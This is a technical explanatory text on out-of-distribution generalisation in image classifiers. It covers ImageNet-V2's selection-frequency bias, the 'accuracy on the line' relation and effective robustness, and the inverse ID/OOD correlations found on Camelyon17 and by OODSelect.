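Using more workers per image reduces the bias. In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues assumed that true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set then follows the ImageNet distribution, where n is the number of workers per image and α and β set the shape of the unfiltered Flickr distribution. The rest follows the Flickr distribution. With α = β = 2, the Flickr share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

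Recht and colleagues could not detect the bias in their own averages because they had used the same votes to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas in the first measurement ImageNet-V2 had been 2 points higher. Both values were well above the earlier ones, probably because the new study paid more and admitted only workers with good records. The bias also appeared in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

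They then estimated how accurate the models would be if ImageNet-V2 had the same distribution of true selection frequencies as the original images. Reweighting the images by the new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still noisy, so this correction was incomplete. The jackknife, a standard method for reducing such bias, brought the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the noise brought it to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of ±1.5. By this last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

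The models' errors on ImageNet-V2 are still real, and the correction changes only their explanation. Most of the drop comes from the test set having more images that people find doubtful, which is an unintended distribution shift. The remaining 3.6 points could come from other shifts or from overfitting. That remainder could also shrink further, because the noise model doesn't account for some workers selecting more images than others.

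The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. Engstrom and colleagues estimated the slope at 1.13 ± 0.05 before correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it. A slope of 1 still means that progress on the old images carried over in full to the new ones. But at the bottom of the interval, each point gained on the old set would correspond to a gain of only 0.92 points on the new one, so the corrected estimate doesn't rule out a little overfitting.

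### Label errors and ambiguous classes

An image can have a low selection frequency because its label is doubtful. Some ImageNet classes overlap so much that no label can be clearly right. "Missile" and "projectile, missile" are separate classes, as are "screen, CRT screen" and "monitor". A photograph of an Indian elephant with tusks could also belong in the class "tusker".

Many images also show objects from several classes but have only one label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that accuracy was more than 10% lower on such images for every model tested. The difference almost vanished when the label of any object in the image counted as correct. In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the official label.

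In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (March 2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues measured how much labels can affect a comparison between models. They relabelled all 31,250 validation images in 625 ImageNet classes, leaving out most wild animals because these need expert knowledge. Annotators listed every ImageNet class they could see in each image. They found one class in 57.8% of the images, several in 37.9% and none in 4.3%. In 9.5% of the images, they found at least one class but rejected the official label.

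The researchers then scored the same predictions against both sets of labels. With the new labels, a prediction counted as correct if it matched any class in the image. If the image contained none of the classes, every prediction counted as correct.

| Model | Type | Official labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Trained on images with captions | 84.1% | 87.1% |
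| GPT-4o | General multimodal model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | General multimodal model | 68.7% | 76.7% |

EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points, so about 6 points of the original gap came from the labels and the scoring rule. The generous treatment of images without a class has little effect on the new gap, which is 8.0 points when those images are left out.

The likely reason is that EVA-02 had learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels, including the mistakes. On images with a single class where the annotators confirmed the official label, EVA-02 scored 96.4% and GPT-4o 86.1%. Where the annotators replaced the official label, EVA-02 scored 26.8% and GPT-4o 38.3%.

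The new labels contain errors too. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck the images where the new labels had replaced the official one, this time with suggestions from GPT-4o and other sources. In about half of these difficult cases, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The first round may also have been biased, because annotators saw the models' top 20 predictions for each image.

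These results show that a network's ID accuracy can partly reflect skill at reproducing one dataset's labels, which helps less when other people label the images. They don't measure the drop on ImageNet-V2, because they compare types of model on the original validation images.

### Later models on ImageNet-V2

Newer networks still lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues tested 315 networks from a public library, including the 100 with the highest accuracy on the original images. All of them scored lower on ImageNet-V2, by roughly 6 to 14 points. The smallest drops are below the 9.2 points that the line from 2019 predicts even for a model with a perfect score on the original images. The study predates the models of 2026.

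Anzaku and colleagues argue that most of the drop comes from allowing only one label per image. When they accepted any valid label, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 of the 315 networks lost less than one point. They attribute this to the larger share of images with several valid labels in ImageNet-V2, about 48% compared with 16% in the original set.

This comparison probably understates the remaining gap, because different teams relabelled the two sets, and a model is more likely to be marked correct when an image has more accepted labels. The labels for ImageNet-V2 came from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which gives two labels to 23.85% of the images and more than two to 24.03%. The labels for the original images came from an earlier project, ReaL. Kisel and colleagues found several classes in 37.9% of the original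 images they checked, more than twice ReaL's share.

In an earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite, one team labeled 1,000 images from each set. Multiple labels were valid for 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. That 4.4-point difference could explain only a small part of the 11-point drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues' correction is better evidence about the cause, because the same workers judged old and new images side by side without knowing which were which.

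## How accuracy on new data tracks test accuracy across models

In the replications, a model's accuracy on the old test set almost determined its accuracy on the new one. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested whether this also held for larger shifts and other kinds of model. They trained more than 3,000 models and evaluated them, along with partly trained versions, about 100,000 times. For many pairs of datasets, out-of-distribution accuracy was close to a linear function of in-distribution accuracy after a probit transform of both. They called this "accuracy on the line".

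The mathematical limit on the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy allows two models with the same ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracies whenever the two distributions are far apart. It therefore gives no reason to expect OOD accuracy to track ID accuracy across models.

### The method

For each pair of distributions, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models on images from the first distribution, varying the design, the training settings, the number of images and the random seed.
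2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the first distribution and on images from the second.
3. Apply the probit transform to both accuracies, plot each model as a point, and fit a straight line.

The probit of an accuracy a, written Φ⁻¹(a), is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. An increase from 84.1% to 97.7% is therefore as large on the probit scale as an increase from 50% to 84.1%.

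The transform is useful because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages has to fail somewhere. The plain line for ImageNet-V2, for example, gives a negative accuracy to any model that scores below 18% on the original images. Probits have no upper or lower limit. The fitted relation is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v

where u is the slope and v the intercept.

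### A worked prediction

Two of the networks that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet-V2 are enough to draw a line.

| Model | ID accuracy | Probit | OOD accuracy | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.164 | 44.0% | −0.151 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.950 | 72.2% | 0.589 |

The slope is (0.589 + 0.151) / (0.950 − 0.164) = 0.941, and the intercept is −0.151 − 0.941 × 0.164 = −0.305. A third network, ResNet-152, has an ID accuracy of 78.3%, which is a probit of 0.782. The line gives 0.941 × 0.782 − 0.305 = 0.431, which converts to a predicted accuracy of Φ(0.431) = 66.7%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%.

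The same line also works for Fisher vectors, the older method whose accuracy the plain line missed by 5.3 points. It predicts 25.3%, and the measured accuracy was 24.1%.

The slope on the probit scale is 0.941, while the slope in plain percentages was 1.11. Both are correct because a step on the probit scale equals fewer percentage points near 83% than near 72%. A strong model can therefore gain more points on the new images than on the old ones even though the probit slope is below 1. On this line, the OOD gap is 12 points for a model with 50% ID accuracy and 8.4 points for one with 90%.

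### How closely the models follow the line

R² is the share of the variation in the transformed OOD accuracies that the line accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

| Training images | New images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second replication | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes drawn from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
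| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS, 2002–2013 | FMoW-WILDS, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |

FMoW-WILDS is one of the datasets that *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled to study shifts that arise in real applications. Its satellite images show 62 types of land or building use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD test set has 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. Researchers often score models on the worst of five world regions, usually Africa, which adds a shift in geography to the shift in time. The line relating OOD accuracy to test accuracy across models fits about equally well for the worst region and for the average.

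Results on two other WILDS datasets fit a line less closely. In iWildCam-WILDS, models identify animals in photographs from 243 motion-triggered cameras and are then tested on photographs from 48 other cameras. R² was 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Some of this scatter is measurement error, because many species have ten or fewer test images and the score, macro-F1, gives every species equal weight. In Camelyon17-WILDS, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, the models' results follow no precise line.

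A high R² is easier to reach when the models differ widely in accuracy, so it does not measure how far off a single prediction might be. Miller and colleagues therefore conjecture that, for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the line is correct to within one percentage point for every model trained in the standard way, by minimising average error on ID data alone.

### What moves a model along the line

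Most training choices move a model along the line. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier applied to the pixels, a random-features model, and ResNets. They varied settings such as network depth and learning rate, trained on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images, and evaluated the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data. R² stayed above 0.99 for CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and the fog images.

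When the models' accuracy on new data was plotted against their test accuracy, the points fell close to a line. A ResNet stopped halfway through training therefore has about the same accuracy on new data as a much simpler model with the same test accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are not neural networks, also followed the line.

A better model design or more images from the same source should therefore raise accuracy on new data, but only by as much as the gain in test accuracy predicts. Pretraining on other data can make accuracy on new data higher than test accuracy predicts, though it often doesn't.

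### Effective robustness

The line lets researchers separate two reasons why a model might do well on new images. It may be a better classifier in general, or it may lose less accuracy than other classifiers of the same quality. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on shifted images, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

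Their measure, effective robustness, is how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In this formula, acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(acc₁) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues fitted β only to standard models, meaning those trained on ImageNet alone with no special technique for robustness. They used the logit transform, ln(a / (1 − a)), which gives nearly the same results as the probit. In the worked example, ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points. Taori and colleagues report 0.27, using a line fitted to 78 models instead of the example's two. Nearly all their standard models were within about one point of the line on ImageNet-V2, which is consistent with the later conjecture.

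A model can have high effective robustness and still not be useful. Suppose PNASNet answered half of all images normally and guessed among the 1,000 classes for the rest. Its ID accuracy would fall to 41.5% and its OOD accuracy to 36.2%. The line gives an expected OOD accuracy of 30.6% at that ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness would be about 5.5 points, even though it had lost half its accuracy on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model before the intervention. In this example, it would be −36 points.

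Some later papers use "effective robustness" for a different quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. By that definition, PNASNet scores 0.87 and AlexNet 0.78, although both lie exactly on the line in the worked example.

### Robustness to natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, and others were natural shifts, which use new, unmodified images. The best-known test sets of both kinds are variants of ImageNet.

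| Test set | ImageNet classes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | New photographs collected by the original procedure |
| ObjectNet | 113 | Photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | Renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
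| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | Validation images with added noise, blur, weather or digital damage |

These sets vary in size. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) lists 7,500 images for ImageNet-A, 30,000 for ImageNet-R and 50,000 for ImageNet-Sketch. Researchers still use them, and *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (November 2026) reports results on four of the six. When a set covers only some of the classes, ID accuracy has to be measured on original images of those classes, because choosing among 200 options is easier than choosing among 1,000.

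The line relating test accuracy to accuracy on new data fitted almost perfectly for ImageNet-V2 (R² of 1.00 after rounding) and well for ObjectNet (0.95). Techniques meant to make models robust rarely raised their accuracy on these sets above the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data.

Robustness to artificially altered images was also a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between average accuracy on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes chosen to fool the model, it was −0.05. Accuracy on corrupted images better predicted accuracy on video frames, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 on two datasets.

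The benefit of training on altered images can be narrow. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy on such images, while an ordinary network lost 12. But when Taori and colleagues scored both networks on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, the specially trained one lost 18 points and the ordinary one 19.

Some techniques helped with particular shifts. DeepAugment, which trains on images distorted by a second network, put one model 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R when combined with a similar method, AugMix. It gave no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. A claim that a technique makes models robust therefore needs to name the shift. Even a single test set can mix several changes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out that ImageNet-R's images differ from ordinary photographs in shape and perspective as well as style.

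### Why the ImageNet-A line bends

ImageNet-A breaks the pattern because it includes only photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) collected labelled photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then deleted any that the classifiers got right or for which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained.

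Suppose all models find the same images easy, so that a model with 70% accuracy is right on exactly the easiest 70%. A ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy then fails on the hardest 24%, and a filter that keeps only its errors keeps only those images. Every weaker model scores zero on the filtered set. A model with 82% accuracy classifies 6 of every 24 filtered images correctly, or 25%, and one with 88% accuracy gets 50%. Accuracy on the filtered set stays at zero until ordinary accuracy reaches 76%, then rises by about 4 points for each additional point of ordinary accuracy.

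Taori and colleagues needed two separate lines to fit ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, one for models weaker than ResNet-50 and one for stronger models. The weaker models scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is chance for 200 classes. Among the stronger models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

Very low scores on ImageNet-A are partly a result of choosing images that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified, so they overstate how hard the photographs are for later networks. ResNet-50's near-zero score also doesn't indicate how accurate it is on ordinary photographs from the same websites.

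### Two theories of the line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each classifier has a skill k and labels an image correctly with probability Φ(k − τ). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of Φ((k − m) / √(s² + 1)), so the probit of accuracy is a linear function of skill on any test set. Two test sets with different m and s then give a straight line when plotted against each other:

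u = √(s₁² + 1) / √(s₂² + 1) and v = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₂² + 1)

A negative intercept, like the −0.305 in the worked example, means the new images are harder on average than the original ones, and a slope below 1 means their difficulty varies more. Recht and colleagues present this explanation only as an illustration. It assumes that a single number captures a classifier's skill on both test sets, which is close to assuming the result.

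Miller and colleagues start instead from the images and the classifier. Their model makes four assumptions:

- There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1.
- An image is a list x of d numbers. In training, x follows a normal distribution centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction.
- In the new distribution, the centre becomes yμ′, where μ′ = αμ + βΔ, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Δ is a random direction of length 1.
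- The classifier is linear, so it predicts the sign of θ·x, and its weights θ do not depend on Δ.

For an image of class +1, θ·x is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when θ·x is positive, which happens with probability Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)). The other class gives the same result by symmetry, so the probit of ID accuracy is θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ). Putting in the new centre and standard deviation gives

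Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The last term depends on how closely the random direction Δ lines up with the classifier's weights. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d). If d = 100,000 and β/γσ = 0.5, then with 95% probability it changes the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. All linear classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope α/γ. The slope falls when the shift weakens the original difference between the classes (α below 1) or adds noise (γ above 1).

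The theory also indicates when the line should fail. If the training data vary more in some directions than in others, noise of equal strength in every direction breaks the relation, but noise with the same pattern of variation as the data preserves it. Miller and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 images and found an R² of 0.44 with equal noise and 0.93 with matched noise. This is good evidence that the pattern of variation matters, at least for this kind of shift.

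The theory shows that a line is possible, but the proof covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in a simulation. The theory has no intercept, so it predicts that a model with 50% ID accuracy will also have 50% OOD accuracy. That makes sense for two classes, where 50% is chance, but on the ImageNet-V2 line such a model scores 38%. The theory also assumes normal distributions, which real photographs do not follow. Finally, nobody can read α and γ off a new set of unlabelled images, so the theory does not give the line's slope for a new hospital or camera.

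### Choosing a model and predicting its accuracy

When OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy across models, the model with the highest ID accuracy should also have the highest OOD accuracy. A developer can then choose between models without any images from the new source. This works best when the models' ID accuracies are several points apart. Models with similar accuracy can change rank, as when NASNet moved from fourth place on ImageNet to first on ImageNet-V2.

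The developer still needs a reason to believe that the line holds. In the two-cue example, a developer who chose by ID accuracy would have picked the worse model. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data can also reverse the relation. Miller and colleagues suggest that if models' accuracies fall on a line for one shift, they are likely to fall on a line for similar shifts, such as satellite images from another period or region.

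Even if models fall exactly on a line, predicting a model's OOD accuracy requires the line's slope and intercept, and fitting those requires labelled images from the new distribution. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of Flickr photographs. Each gave a good linear fit, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest. A developer who knew only that a network scored 78% on ImageNet and that the new images would follow some line could not have predicted where in that range its accuracy would fall.

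With a labelled sample from the new source, a developer could measure a model's OOD accuracy directly. A line fitted to the results of several models on that sample can also predict the accuracy of models not yet tested on it, but it does not remove the sampling error. With 500 independent images and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If the sample contains too many easy images, most of the models will score too high, and testing more models on the same images will not correct the line.

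## When better test accuracy does not mean better accuracy elsewhere

On the Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark, in-distribution accuracy is a very weak predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. A classifier must decide whether small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes contain tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes the standard split, in which three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies the validation images and the fifth supplies the OOD test images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so patches from the fifth hospital look different from the training patches.

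Miller and colleagues trained a range of models on these patches with different random seeds. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so luck in single runs is not the only cause. Starting from ImageNet weights did not strengthen the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it. Miller and colleagues suggest that the spread may be partly due to errors clustering on patches from the same slide or hospital, because those patches are similar.

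### Many solutions with the same test score

Researchers call this problem underspecification: the training data do not determine which of several equally accurate solutions a network will find, and those solutions differ in OOD accuracy. A small example reproduces the range on Camelyon17. Suppose the colour of the stain gives the right label for 95% of patches from the training hospitals, and so does the shape of the cells. A network follows the stain on a share w of patches, picked at random, and cell shape on the rest. Its accuracy at the training hospitals is

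ID accuracy = w × 95% + (1 − w) × 95% = 95%

for every value of w. At the new hospital, cell shape is still right for 95% of patches, but the stain is right for only 50%:

OOD accuracy = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 95%

This accuracy is 95% for a network that uses only cell shape and 50% for one that uses only the stain. As with the stars and moons, ID accuracy doesn't distinguish the two networks.

The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, can affect which solution a network finds. Testing one trained network therefore doesn't reliably show how the next will perform. A developer might test a network at a new hospital, find that it works, and later retrain it with the same code and data but a new seed. The retrained network could have the same ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy, and the earlier test would no longer apply.

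Camelyon17 is an extreme case. Across repeated training runs on most of the WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 2.6 points for out-of-distribution performance, not much above the 2.0 points for in-distribution performance. They left out two datasets whose out-of-distribution score covers only a small subpopulation. They suggest that training on several sources, and using another to choose between models, may have kept the variation down.

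Labeling a few images from the new hospital can also narrow the choice of model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a set of deliberately varied Camelyon17 models whose accuracy at the fourth and fifth hospitals was unrelated to their in-distribution accuracy. But their accuracy on 1% of the fifth hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000 images, had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on that hospital's test images. If the small sample included patches from the same slides as the test images, the correlation would be weaker for new patients.

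### When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises

The result is worse if the stain indicates the correct label for 97% of patches at the training hospitals instead of 95%. A network that uses only cell shape then has an ID accuracy of 95%, and one that uses only the stain has 97%, while their OOD accuracies are still 95% and 50%. Relying more on the stain lowers OOD accuracy by 22.5 points for each point of ID accuracy gained, so choosing the network with the higher ID accuracy gives the lower OOD accuracy, as in the two-cue example.

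Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for inverse relations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in real data. They started from ten networks that the benchmark's creators had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from scratch, with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every original network, the classifiers built from it that had higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

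The differences in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues used a second method to get a wider range. They trained 24 last layers at once and added a penalty to the usual training error:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (sum over all pairs of the similarity between their gradients)

Here a gradient measures how a classifier's highest score responds to each feature of the image. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have similar gradients, so the penalty pushes the 24 classifiers to use different features. The pattern was much clearer with these models. OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as ID accuracy increased.

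Earlier studies missed the inverse pattern, in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, because of the models they compared. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues in 2022 found several patterns across datasets but never an inverse one. Teney and colleagues reproduced that result from their own data by keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten original networks together. The points then formed a vertical band, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. The original networks differed so much in OOD accuracy (the plot for one runs from 45% to 70%, and for another from 65% to 90%) that pooling them hid the smaller trend within each. Fixing the number of passes also removed the variation that produced the trend. Comparing many network designs does not solve the problem, because different designs often learn similar solutions.

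Teney and colleagues found inverse relations in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, in which the classifier sorts birds into two types and the link between bird and background is reversed in the test images. That result is less surprising because the dataset's creators built in the shortcut and because the score was accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst. Another was a collection of research abstracts from different periods, which had no deliberately built-in shortcut.

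These results show that inverse relations occur outside artificial examples, but not that they are common, and Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often they occur. On Camelyon17, they varied only the last layer and chose the diversity method's settings to give a wide range of ID accuracies. Other researchers have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in this experiment by building knowledge of the task into their models, so the trade-off is not a fixed property of the task.

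The consequences for choosing models are more certain. Many robustness studies keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy and train them all for the same, large number of passes. If the best OOD model has slightly lower ID accuracy, such a study discards it before the OOD test, and the results will seem to confirm that ID accuracy is a safe guide. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions instead. They also suggest, informally, that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy tends to be positive for mild shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and to disappear or reverse for larger ones. A developer can't use this to predict the pattern at a new hospital without knowing how many of the cues in the training data will fail there.

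Wrong labels in the training data can also cause accuracy on new sources to fall as test accuracy rises. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues gave three conditions that are together sufficient to break the usual linear relation between the two accuracies. The model must give noticeable weight to features that are irrelevant to the true label, the shift must on average change those features in a direction that opposes the model's weights, and the model must classify images by only a small margin. Fitting wrong labels can create the first condition, because the relevant features alone do not explain those labels.

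### Searching for hidden failures with OODSelect

As a classifier's accuracy on its original test set rises, its accuracy on a set of images from new sources can rise overall but fall on a large part of that set. For example, a set of 100 new images might contain 70 ordinary images and 30 unusual ones.

| Model | ID accuracy | 70 ordinary images | 30 unusual images | All 100 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
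| A | 80% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 40% | 61% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 30% | 65% |

A developer who saw only the first and last columns would choose model C, which is the worst of the three on the unusual images.

If the unusual images carry no mark, such as a hospital or a diagnosis, someone has to find them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a method called OODSelect that searches for them automatically:

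1. Train many models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers.
2. Build a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per OOD image. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 if it does not.
3. Describe a subset of S images by a list s with one number per image, 1 for images in the subset and 0 for the rest. The accuracy of model i on the subset is then the sum of its entries in the chosen columns, divided by S.
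4. Look for the list s that makes the correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy across models as low as possible, after a probit transform of both.

The number of possible subsets is far too large to try them all. The researchers therefore let each number in s take any value between 0 and 1, which allows them to improve the list in small steps by gradient descent, as in training a network. They minimise

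correlation(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − sum of s)²

The second term keeps the size of the subset close to S. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible correlation, and for some sizes it clearly did not. On one hospital in Camelyon17, for example, the correlation was −0.91 for 1,000 patches, 0.07 for 2,500 and −0.99 for 5,000.

Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models at random to check that a subset is not specific to the models used to find it. They used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to choose the search settings and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report.

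The largest effect was on chest X-rays. The models trained on four public datasets to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the OOD images came from MIMIC-CXR. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 OOD images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. However, the paper's full list of results has −0.46 for a subset of that size, along with −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.02 for 60,000. The exact correlation at 55,000 is therefore uncertain, but both reported values are negative.

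The table uses the full list of results. It shows the largest subset in each image dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for an inverse relation. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few outliers affect it less.

| OOD images | Number | Correlation, all images | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
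|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
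| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that outliers do not drive their results. That holds for the X-rays, but the rank correlation at these sizes is positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so a few models may account for the inverse relation there.

The correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 on all the Camelyon17 images seem to contradict the wide scatter that Miller and colleagues found. The two groups probably tested on different hospitals. Judging by the size of the 1% sample above, the usual test hospital supplied fewer than 100,000 patches, while both hospitals in the table supplied more. Salaudeen and colleagues also varied their models more widely. A mix of weak and strong models can produce a high correlation even if the models near 95% ID accuracy differ greatly.

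### Would such a search always find something?

The correlation on the subset chosen by OODSelect stayed negative for the models held back for the final test. This is good evidence that the result did not come merely from searching through enough images to find a subset that gave it. If models differed only in overall skill, and which images each one got wrong was otherwise pure chance, OODSelect could still collect images that the stronger models happened to miss. But the held-back models would have missed different images, so their correlation on the subset would have been positive again.

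The held-back models were often close relatives of the ones used in the search, such as a ResNet-152 and a ResNet-50. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different design families in each group. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion.

OODSelect was also compared with two simpler ways of choosing images. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the full set. So did the 55,000 X-rays that models most often misclassified, so choosing the hardest images does not explain OODSelect's inverse relation at this size. In small subsets, the hardest images gave correlations of about zero, probably because almost every model got all of them wrong. The difference from OODSelect was less clear at intermediate sizes, where the correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest patches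 from hospital 5.

Wrong labels in the test set could explain part of this. If every label in a group of images is wrong in a two-class task, a model that would score 90% with correct labels scores 10%, and one that would score 80% scores 20%. The better model scores lower, and the same would happen with held-back models because the labels stay the same. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the comparison with the hardest images rules out label noise as the cause, but wrong labels would produce an inverse relation rather than a correlation of zero. Label noise matters for MIMIC-CXR, where radiologists disagreed with many of the labels they checked, though labels for the simpler question of whether an X-ray shows any finding may be more reliable.

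The size of a subset can also make the failure look worse than it is, because a correlation doesn't measure how many more mistakes the stronger models make. Images that every model gets right have almost no effect on the correlation, so the search can add many of them. Suppose a weak model gets 6,000 of 10,000 images right and a strong one gets 5,000. Adding 45,000 images that both get right brings the subset to 55,000 and the scores to 92.7% and 90.9%. The relation is still inverse, but the strong model is only 1.8 points behind instead of 10.

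Salaudeen and colleagues tested their subsets on new models but not on new images. Their search picks images by looking at which models got them right, so a hospital can't tell from these results which future patients would belong to the subset. A stronger test would use half of the images to find a rule, such as a type of patient or camera setting, and then check on the other half whether models with higher ID accuracy do worse on the images that fit the rule.

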